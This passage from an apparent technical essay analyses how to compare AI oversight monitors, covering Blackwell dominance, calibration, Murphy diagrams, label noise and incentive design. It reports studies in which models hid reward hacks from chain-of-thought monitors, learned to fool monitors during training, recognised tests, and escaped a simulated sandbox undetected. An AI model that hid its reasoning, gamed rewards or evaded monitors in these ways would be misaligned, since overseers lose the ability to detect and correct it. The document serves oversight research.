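An overseer who believes the justifications clears every run that contains one, even if A flagged it. The overseer's detection rate falls from 50% to 20%, and expected loss rises to 0.41. A filter that removes the justifications would lower this overseer's expected loss by 0.15 per run, even though the filtered record is a garbling of the full one.

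In OpenAI's tests, the monitors that saw everything generally did best, so they probably weren't this easily fooled on average. But Guan and colleagues found a few cases during training in which text in an agent's final response fooled the monitors. The text seemed designed to fool a reward model, the program that scores an agent's answers during training.

Filtering is also risky, because the designer has to decide in advance what is misleading. If a justification were the only sign of some kind of misbehavior, even an ideal overseer could not detect that misbehavior once the filter removed the justification.

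### Turning activations into text

The gap between information and usable information is probably widest for activations. The text together with a full record of the activations dominates the text alone, but a person looking at millions of numbers learns nothing from them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers learned a lot about activations from earlier tools, but that the tools' outputs remained complex and "don't speak for themselves".

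*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in words. It consists of two language models that Anthropic trains together. A "verbalizer" turns an activation into a text description, and a "reconstructor" tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

The description is a garbling of the activation, because the verbalizer has no other access to the run. An ideal overseer who already has the activation would gain nothing from the description. A human reviewer or a language-model monitor may gain a lot, just as the one-bit overseer does when a program compares the two bits.

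The reconstructor gives some indication of what the description has lost. If it could rebuild every activation exactly, the description would contain the same information as the activation, and each would dominate the other. But the average error can be small even when the description omits information the overseer needs. For example, if an activation consists of 1,000 independent numbers that vary equally, and one of them reveals whether the agent is misbehaving, a description could omit that number and still let the reconstructor account for 99.9% of the variation.

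Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the description. Training two models together could in principle produce wording that the reconstructor decodes but a human reader misunderstands. That would be a steganographic gap between the reconstructor and the reader, even without any intent to hide information.

Anthropic is interested in tools that translate activations into text partly because written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update also says that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary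 line of defense.

### Overseers who misjudge the evidence

An overseer may read the whole record and still misjudge the probability of misbehavior. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2024) asks which ways of updating beliefs preserve Blackwell's order, so that a dominating channel is worth at least as much as the one it dominates in every decision problem. The overseer chooses the action that is best under its own posterior, but Whitmeyer calculates the payoff using the correct posterior.

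The main theorem covers overseers who distort their posteriors systematically: the posterior they reach depends only on the correct posterior, not on which channel produced it. Bayes' rule is the only updating rule in this class under which a dominating channel is never worse and a strictly more informative one is better in at least one decision problem.

If we drop the second requirement and there are three or more states, the only other continuous rule that preserves the order is dogmatic, meaning the overseer holds the same belief whatever it observes. With two states, an overseer also preserves the order if it updates correctly but never lets its posterior rise above some ceiling or fall below some floor.

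Whitmeyer's example of underreaction translates easily into monitoring. Half of all runs misbehave. Stopping a misbehaving run has a payoff of 20, stopping a benign one −30, and allowing any run 0, so the overseer should stop a run when the probability of misbehavior is above 60%. This overseer moves its belief only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. A detailed monitor reports "clear", "suspicious" or "alarming", while a coarse monitor replaces the last two with a single flag.

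| Report | Probability of report | Correct posterior | Overseer's posterior | Average payoff from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1/3 | 0% | 25% | −30 |
| Suspicious | 1/3 | 62.5% | 56.25% | 1.25 |
| Alarming | 1/3 | 87.5% | 68.75% | 13.75 |
| Flag (suspicious or alarming) | 2/3 | 75% | 62.5% | 7.50 |

With the coarse monitor, the overseer stops every flagged run and gets an expected value of 5 per run. With the detailed monitor, it stops only the alarming runs and gets about 4.58, because it underestimates the risk of the suspicious ones and allows them. An overseer that updates correctly gets 5 with either monitor.

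Underreaction is still a fairly mild mistake. Whitmeyer recounts earlier results by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri showing that someone who underreacts never does worse with information than without it. Someone who overreacts can do much worse, and for some payoffs the loss has no limit. Suppose a monitor in the same decision problem either clears a run with certainty or raises the probability of misbehavior to 56.25%. The right response is to allow every run, for a payoff of 0. An overseer who takes the second report to mean 62.5% stops those runs and loses about 1.67 per run on average.

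Monitor C's many false alarms can hurt an overreacting overseer in the same way. At a 1% prior, a flag from C raises the probability of misbehavior to only 4.3%. If a miss is 9.9 times as bad as a false alarm, stopping a run makes sense only when that probability is above 9.2%, so an ideal overseer would ignore C. An overseer who believes a flag from C means a 20% probability of misbehavior stops every flagged run. This overseer's scaled loss is 0.21, compared with 0.10 with no monitor and 0.06 with monitor A. A developer who doubts that reviewers take base rates into account therefore has another reason to prefer a monitor with few false alarms, or to show reviewers the correct posterior along with the flag.

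The theorem depends on the distortion being the same for every channel. Whitmeyer constructs another rule that preserves Blackwell's order but says this rule lacks the regular structure that singles out Bayes' rule. Familiar models of human error, such as conservatism and confirmation bias, violate the order.

### Reports that discourage further inquiry

Even an overseer who updates correctly can make worse decisions if a report leads them to investigate less, and *Does AI Help or Harm?* works out when this can happen. In its model, investigating further takes effort in proportion to how much it is expected to reduce the person's uncertainty. The person weighs decision quality against this effort, but the analysis counts only decision quality.

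When there are only two possible states, advice never makes decisions worse on average, whatever the actions and payoffs. All possible beliefs then lie on a line between the two states, so advice can change how much the person investigates but can't shift the investigation from one distinction to another. Advice therefore won't worsen the average decision of an overseer who only has to tell benign runs from misbehaving ones, provided the model correctly describes the effort that investigating takes.

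Harm is possible with only three states. In a medical example, a patient has a mild condition with probability 30%, a condition that makes treatment harmful with probability 60%, and a severe condition with probability 10%. Treatment has payoffs of 1, −3 and 3 respectively, and no treatment has a payoff of 0. Without advice, the doctor orders tests that cost the equivalent of 0.244, and the treatment decisions are worth 0.364.

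Suppose an AI system then identifies every severe case perfectly. The doctor treats those patients and neither tests nor treats the others, because the tests no longer seem worth their cost. The decisions are now worth 0.10 × 3 = 0.30, about 17.6% less than before. Saving the cost of the tests leaves the doctor better off overall, but patients with the mild condition no longer get treatment that would have helped them.

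An organization that employs human reviewers may be in a similar position to those patients. It cares about the decisions, but the reviewers have to do the work of examining logs. A monitor that reliably detects the most serious kind of misbehavior could lead reviewers to stop looking for other kinds.

Advice can also lead a person to divide their attention among too many categories. In an example with four categories, correctly identifying any of the three serious ones is worth 30 and correctly identifying the routine one is worth 5. Advice that makes the routine category seem more likely draws some of the person's attention to it, and decision quality falls by about 0.6%.

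Making advice easier to understand doesn't necessarily help. If interpreting a report takes more effort than investigating directly, the person ignores the report and investigates as before. If interpreting it takes no effort, the person may read it, stop investigating and make worse decisions. So a tool that turns activations into readable text could give reviewers more usable information and still worsen their decisions if they stop checking the logs themselves. To detect this, *Does AI Help or Harm?* recommends recording how much follow-up testing and verification people do, as well as their final decisions.

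## What test data can establish about a ranking

So far, this section has treated the error rates of monitors A and C as known. A developer has to estimate such rates by testing each monitor on runs whose true state has already been labeled. Any ranking then depends on how many runs the developer has, whether the labels are right, and how closely the runs resemble those the overseer will face later.

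### A ranking of scores is not a ranking of channels

A monitor's scores are a garbling of the record it reads, so even with plenty of correctly labeled runs, their ROC curve is only a lower bound on the best curve achievable from that record. A monitor that reads the chain-of-thought may therefore outperform one that reads the action log, even if the log contains better evidence.

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published a set of tasks that show how large this gap can be. One task is to predict, from unfinished reasoning, whether the open model Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens (short pieces of text). A simple classifier based on word frequencies did far better than GPT-5.2, although both were given the same text. The difference can't come from the channel, so GPT-5.2 must have failed to use some of the evidence in the text.

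Good calibration doesn't rule out such a loss. Suppose a monitor assigns a 30% probability of misbehavior to each of 1,000 runs, and 300 of them are misbehaving. The monitor is perfectly calibrated on these runs. But suppose the agent edited a test file in half of them, and 50% of those runs are misbehaving, compared with 10% of the rest. The monitor gives both groups the same score, so adjusting the scores can't separate them. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, uses the term "grouping loss" for the gap between the observable information and the information a calibrated score uses.

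### Comparing losses at every threshold

Two monitors' scores are rarely on the same scale, so a tester has to convert them into probabilities before comparing them. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends isotonic regression, which sorts the runs by score and merges neighboring groups until the share of misbehaving runs never falls as the score rises. Each run's probability is then the share of misbehaving runs in its group. The ROC curve of these probabilities is the concave hull of the original curve, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it.

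Isotonic regression never reverses the order of the scores, so in the earlier example of a monitor whose "medium" rating was more suspicious than its "high" rating, it would merge the two. At a false-alarm rate of 15%, the overseer would then detect 52.5% of misbehavior instead of the 63% it could detect with the ratings in the right order. If a monitor has only a few possible scores, the tester can avoid this by calculating the share of misbehaving runs separately for each score.

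The tester can then compare expected losses. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) plot the average loss against the threshold θ for stopping a run, where a false alarm has a loss of θ and a miss has a loss of 1 − θ. They call this graph a Murphy diagram. If one monitor's curve is lower at every threshold, that monitor is better for every overseer who uses the probabilities to choose between stopping a run and allowing it.

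For calibrated probabilities, this is Blackwell's comparison in another form. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if randomly altering the first one's forecasts can reproduce the second one's and keep them calibrated. They show that this is equivalent to dominance in Blackwell's sense, and that a tester can check it by comparing one sum at every threshold:

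$$R(\theta) = \sum_{x < \theta} (\theta - x)\, \nu(x)$$

Here ν(*x*) is the share of runs that get the probability *x*. The more refined forecaster's *R* is at least as high at every θ. If *p* is the share of misbehaving runs, the height of the Murphy curve is θ(1 − *p*) − *R*(θ), so a higher *R* means a lower loss.

If half of all runs misbehave, the loss at a threshold of 50% is 0.128 with A and 0.075 with C. At 90% it is 0.030 with A and 0.050 with C. The two Murphy curves cross once, as do the ROC curves. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, for any two calibrated forecasts, the Murphy curves cross the same number of times as the ROC curves.

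Recalibration can change which forecast looks better. One of their examples compares four sets of solar flare forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts score 0.184 and Trinity College Dublin's score 0.193, so the Korean ones seem better. But most of Dublin's disadvantage comes from poor calibration. After recalibration, Dublin's score falls to about 0.16 and the Korean score only to about 0.18. Someone who can recalibrate the forecasts should therefore generally prefer Dublin's, even though the Korean ones are better when taken at face value.

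For two monitors, the whole procedure is:

1. Collect runs with known states and apply both monitors to the same runs.
2. Use some of the runs to convert each monitor's scores into probabilities.
3. Adjust the probabilities to the base rate expected in use, by multiplying the odds of misbehavior by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones.
4. Calculate both monitors' average losses at every threshold on the remaining runs, weighting misbehaving and benign runs to match the new base rate.
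5. Plot the difference with a confidence band, for example by redrawing the test runs at random many times and recording how much the difference varies.

Using separate runs for the second and fourth steps matters a great deal in small tests. Suppose a monitor assigns scores at random, and the tester has two misbehaving and two benign runs. The six possible orders of misbehaving and benign runs are equally likely, so the monitor's AUROC averages 0.5. If the tester recalibrates the scores on the same four runs, the average rises to 0.73, because isotonic regression keeps orderings that are right by chance and turns wrong ones into ties.

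Ehm and colleagues draw pointwise 95% confidence bands, which apply to each threshold separately. These are enough to show that one monitor is better throughout a range, because it has to pass the test at every threshold in that range. But they can't establish that two curves cross if the tester chose the thresholds with the largest differences after seeing the data. At very low and very high thresholds, both monitors lead to the same blanket decision, so the true difference is zero. The tester therefore can't show a strict advantage there, only that one monitor is at most slightly worse.

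Some published comparisons leave out the bands. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman and colleagues recalibrated 300 novices' judgments of blood cells, then compared the judgments made before the novices saw an AI system's predictions with those made after. The later judgments were more informative at every threshold, but only barely. They assessed this from a graph and call the analysis descriptive rather than inferential.

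### How uncertain is a likelihood ratio of 50?

Suppose a tester applies monitor A to 50 misbehaving runs and 1,000 benign ones, and it flags 25 of the first group and 10 of the second. The estimated likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.50/0.01 = 50. The usual approximation for the standard error of its logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{25} - \frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{10} - \frac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.345$$

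The 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 to 98. At a 1% prior, the probability that a flagged run is misbehaving could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the ten false alarms. Doubling the number of misbehaving runs only narrows the interval to between 26 and 95, but testing 10,000 benign runs instead of 1,000 narrows it to between 36 and 70. Estimating the ratio to within about 10% would take roughly 1,000 misbehaving runs and 73,000 benign ones. Dominance depends on a channel's most extreme likelihood ratios, which tests estimate least precisely because the observations that produce them are rare in one of the states.

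Even so, the smaller test is large enough to show that A and C are incomparable. If C flags 45 of the misbehaving runs and 200 of the benign ones, the interval for its flags is 3.9 to 5.3, far below A's, so a flag from A is clearly stronger evidence of misbehavior. The interval for C's silence is 3.5 to 18, compared with 1.5 to 2.6 for A, so C's silence is clearly stronger evidence that a run is benign.

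The test is less useful for choosing between the two monitors. C overtakes A at an estimated weighted cost ratio of 0.475, but the interval is roughly 0.31 to 0.73 if the monitors' errors are independent. The overseer from earlier examples, with a 1% prior and losses of 50 and 1, has a ratio of 0.51. That is inside the interval, so these data don't establish which monitor is better for that overseer.

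The estimates quickly become less precise as the misbehaving runs are split among more kinds of misbehavior. If the 50 misbehaving runs include ten of each of five kinds, and A flags five of the ten sabotage runs, its detection rate for sabotage could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

### Why the exact garbling test fails on real data

Monitor B is monitor A with a fifth of its flags lost at random, so A dominates B by construction. A tester who doesn't know this could estimate both tables and run the garbling test on them. The test requires the likelihood ratio of a flag from B to be no higher than that of a flag from A. The true ratios are equal, so B's estimated ratio comes out higher about half the time, and the test then wrongly reports that A doesn't dominate B. Collecting more runs tends to shrink the gap between the estimates, but the test still fails about half the time.

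The tester can do better by estimating the deficiency, the smallest error with which someone can imitate B from A. If each estimated flag rate is within one percentage point of the true rate, the estimated deficiency is within 0.02 of its true value. A tester who gets a small estimate can then reasonably conclude that A comes close to dominating B. But estimating a detection rate near 50% that precisely takes about 9,600 misbehaving runs, which few testers have. Knowing that B receives its flags from A through a faulty alert system is much stronger evidence of dominance than any test of this size.

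### Where the labels come from

Testers can instruct an agent to carry out a secret side task in some runs and label those runs as misbehavior. But agents in such tests have mostly acted conspicuously, so a monitor may detect a smaller share of misbehaving runs when an agent hides its actions well.

OpenAI elicits cheating with coding tasks that are meant to have no honest solution. Testers make some of these tasks by dividing the length of a known solution by some factor and using the result as the length limit. Researchers who rebuilt the tasks in 2026 found that a few had honest solutions. In one case the limit was 96 characters, and an open model wrote a valid 93-character program. In other runs the agent changed the limit because it thought the number was a typo. A monitor's measured score changed by about 17 percentage points depending on which of these runs counted as cheating.

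Tests that add a hint to a question and look for its influence label answers by statistical comparison, and these labels can also be wrong. Suppose a hint has no effect, and a model picks option D 25% of the time with or without it. The tester samples 30 answers under each condition. For about 44% of such questions, D will be more common with the hint by chance, by about ten percentage points on average. The tester would then attribute about a third of the D answers given with the hint to its influence, and a monitor that correctly reported no influence would appear to have missed it in all of them.

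Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this had distorted one of their own results. Late in a training run, the model had mostly stopped failing on purpose, so their test of deliberate failure was scoring monitors on noise, which made monitoring appear less effective. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question shows a clear effect and the other 40% to score the monitor, so that a lucky sample can't both select a question and inflate its measured effect. Fewer than 10% of the questions still qualify late in that run, so they no longer consider a score there reliable enough to report.

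Stricter selection leaves fewer questions. When other researchers ran hint tests on three open models, only 3% to 24% of the questions qualified, depending on the model and the question set. The qualifying questions differ between models, so their scores don't come from the same test. The researchers concluded that the field still needs better evaluations, especially more that involve harmful actions instead of hints.

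Wrong labels usually make a monitor look worse than it is. If one in ten runs labeled misbehaving is actually benign, the measured likelihood ratio of A's flags falls from 50 to 45. If instead one in a hundred runs labeled benign is actually misbehaving, the ratio falls from 50 to 34. In both cases the measured ROC curve is lower than the true one, provided that labeling mistakes are independent of the monitor's output among runs with the same true state.

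When mistakes in the labels do depend on the monitor's output, a test can also make the monitor look better than it is. If investigators look for misbehavior only in the runs that A flags, every misbehaving run they find is one that A detected, so A's measured detection rate is 100%. The measured rate can also be too high when a language model labels the runs and a closely related model monitors them, because both may miss the same misbehavior.

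### When the runs change

A table estimated on one kind of task may be wrong for another. Ivanova and colleagues tested each method on familiar material and on a new kind. In one task, a prompt says that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, always the correct one, and the monitor must judge whether the model followed the professor or reached the answer independently. The familiar questions were mostly moral dilemmas, and the new ones were about everyday physical tasks. The table shows g-mean² scores, where random guessing scores 0.25.

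| Method | Record it reads | Familiar questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | Text | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | Activations | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The probe did worse than both text methods on familiar questions and better than both on new ones. In a task that tested whether a model was merely agreeing with the user, a linear probe scored 0.81 on familiar material and GPT-5.2 with a few examples scored 0.83, but both fell to about chance on new material.

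Some of these declines reflect badly placed thresholds more than lost information. Each method kept the threshold that worked best on its tuning data. In a task about how confident a model will claim to be, one probe had a g-mean² near zero on new material but an AUROC of 0.6, so its scores still ordered the runs somewhat better than chance. An overseer gets no benefit from that ordering with the old threshold, but may recover some by labeling a few new runs and recalibrating.

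The number of runs in such tests can make the results look more certain than they are. The 1,196 runs on the new hint questions covered only 20 questions, and runs on the same question tend to be similar. If the correlation between two runs on one question were 0.5, all 1,196 would be about as informative as 39 independent runs. The tester should therefore compute confidence bands by resampling whole questions instead of single runs.

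A method can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the behavior. In the agreement task, a measure of how undecided the model was during its reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83, competitive with the best methods. A monitor that relied on this measure would do well on this test but might fail on a model that is sure of its answer and flatters the user anyway.

### Ranking channels when the base rate is unknown

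A developer may know a monitor's error rates but have no idea how often a new model misbehaves. For decisions about single runs, this doesn't affect dominance, which holds at every prior. But some decisions depend on the base rate itself, such as whether to withdraw the model, and for these the overseer can use the share of all runs that a monitor flags. If a monitor has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, and flags a share *m* of a very large number of runs, the base rate is

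$$p = \frac{m - f}{d - f}$$

If monitor A flags 1.49% of runs, the base rate is 1%. Monitor C would flag 20.7% of the same runs, which also implies a base rate of 1%. The two monitors are therefore equally good for estimating the base rate, although neither dominates the other.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, studies this situation for any number of states. The decision maker sees the exact distribution of a channel's observations, considers every mix of states that could have produced it, and chooses the action with the best worst-case payoff. One channel is at least as good as another in every such problem exactly when any change in the mix of states that leaves the first channel's distribution the same also leaves the second's the same. Equivalently, the second channel's table equals the first one's multiplied by some matrix, which may contain negative numbers.

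Imitating A from C failed earlier because it required flagging −13% of the runs C doesn't flag. But we can still calculate the share of runs A would flag by subtraction, as 0.57 × 20.7% − 0.13 × 79.3% = 1.49%. Rosenthal's order therefore ranks more pairs than Blackwell's.

It still leaves some pairs unranked when there are more states than observations. For example, the totals from Liu's channel P can reveal misbehavior that is 70% sabotage but not misbehavior split equally between sabotage and cheating, while the reverse is true for channel Q.

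With a limited number of runs, A and C are no longer equally good. From 10,000 runs, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 0.5% to 1.5% with A and zero to 2.1% with C, because C's many false alarms vary by more than the number of misbehaving runs. But A's interval assumes that its false-alarm rate is exactly 1%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the same number of flags would imply a base rate of 2%, and if it were 1.5%, false alarms alone would account for all the flags. A test that finds ten false alarms in 1,000 benign runs can't rule out either rate.

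## AI systems whose behavior depends on how they are monitored

If an agent changes its behavior once the overseer starts using monitor C, the error rates from earlier tests no longer describe C, and C's ranking relative to A can change.

Suppose C's false-alarm rate stays at 20% while its detection rate falls. A's ROC curve reaches about 59.6% at that false-alarm rate, so once C detects less than that, A dominates it. (Below about 10% the dominance would end again, because a flag from C would then be stronger evidence of a benign run than silence from A.)

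Many overseers should switch to A well before that point. If C's detection rate is *d*, C becomes better than A at a weighted cost ratio of 0.19/(*d* − 0.5) and stops being useful at a ratio of 0.8/(1 − *d*).

| C's detection rate | C overtakes A at *r* = | C stops being useful at *r* = |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.475 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 4 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

For the overseer with a 1% prior and losses of 50 and 1, A becomes the better monitor once C's detection rate drops below 87.6%.

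### Changes that developers and testers have observed

Google accidentally produced a change of this kind. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (solutions that exploit a flaw in the grading) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

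During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

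If hacks became 26% more common, the hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, and those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen.

Suppose monitor C's detection rate fell in proportion to the share of hacks that the model mentions, from 90% to about 64%, and misbehavior rose from 1% of runs to 1.26%. With the usual losses, the overseer's expected loss with C would rise from 0.25 to 0.42 per run. With A, it would be 0.32 if A's error rates stayed the same. Real monitors might do better, since they can sometimes infer a hack that the model never mentions in its reasoning.

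A developer can lose the chain of thought as a way to monitor a model even without penalizing the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several causes that other researchers have identified, including architectures that reason internally instead of in text and the use of one model to produce both the reasoning and the graded output. It adds another, a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants.

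OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines how each stage of a model's development affects monitorability, using two proxies: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the content of its reasoning. Models that predict text better after their initial training, as measured by lower perplexity, can do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain-of-thought as they become more intelligent.

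Developers generally aim for lower perplexity, so this part of the problem doesn't come from the choice of monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks those models can do without written reasoning.

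Testing at the UK AI Security Institute also suggests that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in these tests, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

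These results concern what models can do, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. They show how much C's table could change, but not how much it has changed.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over their chains of thought and described this as reassuring. When UK AISI's testers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The UK AISI report has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

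A developer may also not notice that a channel is at risk. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

The informativeness of action logs isn't fixed either. In another UK AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

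If both channels are getting worse, their ranking depends on which gets worse faster, and that can't be determined from old measurements of either one. Taylor and colleagues report that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they expected.

New measurements also have a weakness, because an agent may behave differently in a test than in real work. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, reports that leading models are increasingly able to recognize tests and adjust their behavior. When a model does this, the tester learns only the table of an agent that knows it is being tested. The experts disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

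### Training reasoning to stay informative

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also make it more informative. Anwar and colleagues tried this on three tasks: writing short programs, solving hard math problems, and translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. Each task had a grader with a flaw the model could exploit. A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was exploiting that flaw.

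The earlier example, in which models wrote genuine-looking reasoning and then exploited the grader, comes from the math task. The monitor's accuracy also fell sharply on the Lean task, again without any reward that depended on the monitor. When Anwar and colleagues added a reward for satisfying the monitor, its accuracy fell further, on all three tasks. On the programming task, the model exploited the flaw less often for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, but then went back to exploiting it, and the monitor no longer detected this.

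Their remedy rewards the model when its reasoning makes its output predictable. For each prompt *x*, the model produces 16 pieces of reasoning *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>16</sub>, each followed by an output. An output *o* that followed the reasoning *z* earns

$$\hat{I} = \log \pi(o \mid z, x) - \log \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o \mid z_k, x)$$

where π is the model's own probability of producing that output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15 pieces. The average is about 0.14, so the score is ln(0.8/0.14), or about 1.7. If the output is equally probable after all 16, the reasoning hasn't helped to predict it and the score is zero. Anwar and colleagues divide the score by the output's length and cap it before adding it to the reward.

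The score estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output. It requires no labels or monitor, so the model can't earn it by persuading a monitor. With the score added, the model unlearned the exploit on the programming task and never learned it on the math task, even though it was still rewarded for satisfying the monitor. On the Lean task, it exploited the flaw less often but didn't stop.

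Anwar and colleagues also had another model rate the final reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, which is how completely it explains the answer.

| Task | Task reward only | With reward for satisfying the monitor | With both that and the information reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.81 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| Math | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Lean | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

On the math task, the model that had learned to fool the monitor received nearly the same rating (3.27) as the one that hadn't (3.33). Legibility ratings were above 3.9 in all nine cases. Reasoning that looks complete and reads well is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can rely on it.

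The information reward also has a gap in theory. With *Y* as the attribute that the overseer wants to detect, the quantity it estimates splits into two parts:

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = I(Y; Z \mid X) + I(O; Z \mid X, Y)$$

Only the first part helps the overseer. A model could earn the reward by explaining which algorithm it will use without mentioning whether the code cheats. If training only added material about the output, the new reasoning would dominate the old, because an overseer could ignore the additions. But the reward doesn't prevent training from replacing useful material with something else. In the experiments, monitor accuracy mostly rose with the estimated information. This relationship was weak on the Lean task, which may be why the method worked less well there.

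A more capable model might learn to earn the reward without informing anyone. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B and explained in the prompt how the reward works. With one version of the prompt, the share of reasoning texts that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55%. But a judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of cases, and the information estimate rose from 0.051 to at most 0.064. Anwar and colleagues don't consider the difference meaningful, but the jump in repetition suggests that the reward could become less reliable with stronger models.

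In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) apply the same idea as a separate stage after ordinary training. They started with three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable: one through training that shortened it, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on synthetic documents. The added stage improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded first.

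### Channels as a source of incentives

An overseer can also use the fact that behavior responds to monitoring. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard. A principal wants an agent to choose a certain action but can't see it, so the principal has to base the agent's pay on the output of a channel. For an AI agent, training rewards or wider permissions could replace pay.

Suppose an agent saves effort worth 1 by cheating, and the overseer pays it a bonus whenever the monitor raises no alarm. If the monitor has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, cheating lowers the chance of the bonus by *d* − *f*, so the bonus must be at least 1/(*d* − *f*) to deter cheating. With monitor A, the minimum bonus is 2.04, and the overseer pays an honest agent an average of 2.02 per run. Monitor C is much cheaper, with a minimum bonus of 1.43 and an average payment of 1.14.

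The result changes if the overseer can't pay bonuses and instead suspends an agent after a flag. The penalty from a suspension must then be 1/(*d* − *f*). An honest agent's average penalty is 0.02 per run with A and 0.29 with C. A is better if the overseer wants to avoid wrongful suspensions.

Dominance is still a reliable guide here if the agent responds only to its rewards and not to which record the overseer reads. If monitor A dominates monitor B, an overseer with A can imitate B and reward the agent accordingly, so the agent faces the same prospects as with B and has no reason to behave differently. Xia credits Grossman and Hart (1983) with showing that a dominating channel is at least as good in moral hazard problems where the agent's action doesn't affect its attitude to risk. Gjesdal (1982) found that the ranking can fail without this condition. In Gjesdal's example, a random reward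 leaves both sides better off, so even a channel of pure noise is useful to an overseer who can't randomize rewards itself.

When neither channel dominates the other, incentive problems need their own rankings. Under Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle (1979), adding a channel to one the overseer already has lowers the cost of inducing an action exactly when the new channel contains information about the action that the existing one lacks.

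The saving can be large, as Liu's channels P and Q show. Suppose an agent gains 1 from either sabotage or cheating, and its reward depends on whether the log is short or long. An honest agent has a 50% chance of producing a short log, exactly halfway between a saboteur's 20% and a cheater's 80%. However the overseer rewards each kind of log, either sabotage or cheating therefore earns at least as much expected reward as honest work, even before the gain of 1, so P can't deter both. Q can't either, because sabotage makes long reasoning more common and cheating makes it less common. But an overseer with both channels can give an extra reward of 8.33 for a short log and 15 for long reasoning. Sabotage then lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.3 × 8.33 − 0.1 × 15 = 1, and cheating lowers it by 0.233 × 15 − 0.3 × 8.33 = 1, which is just enough to deter both. The rewards have to vary by many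 times the gain from deviating, so the scheme would suit an agent that doesn't mind risk.

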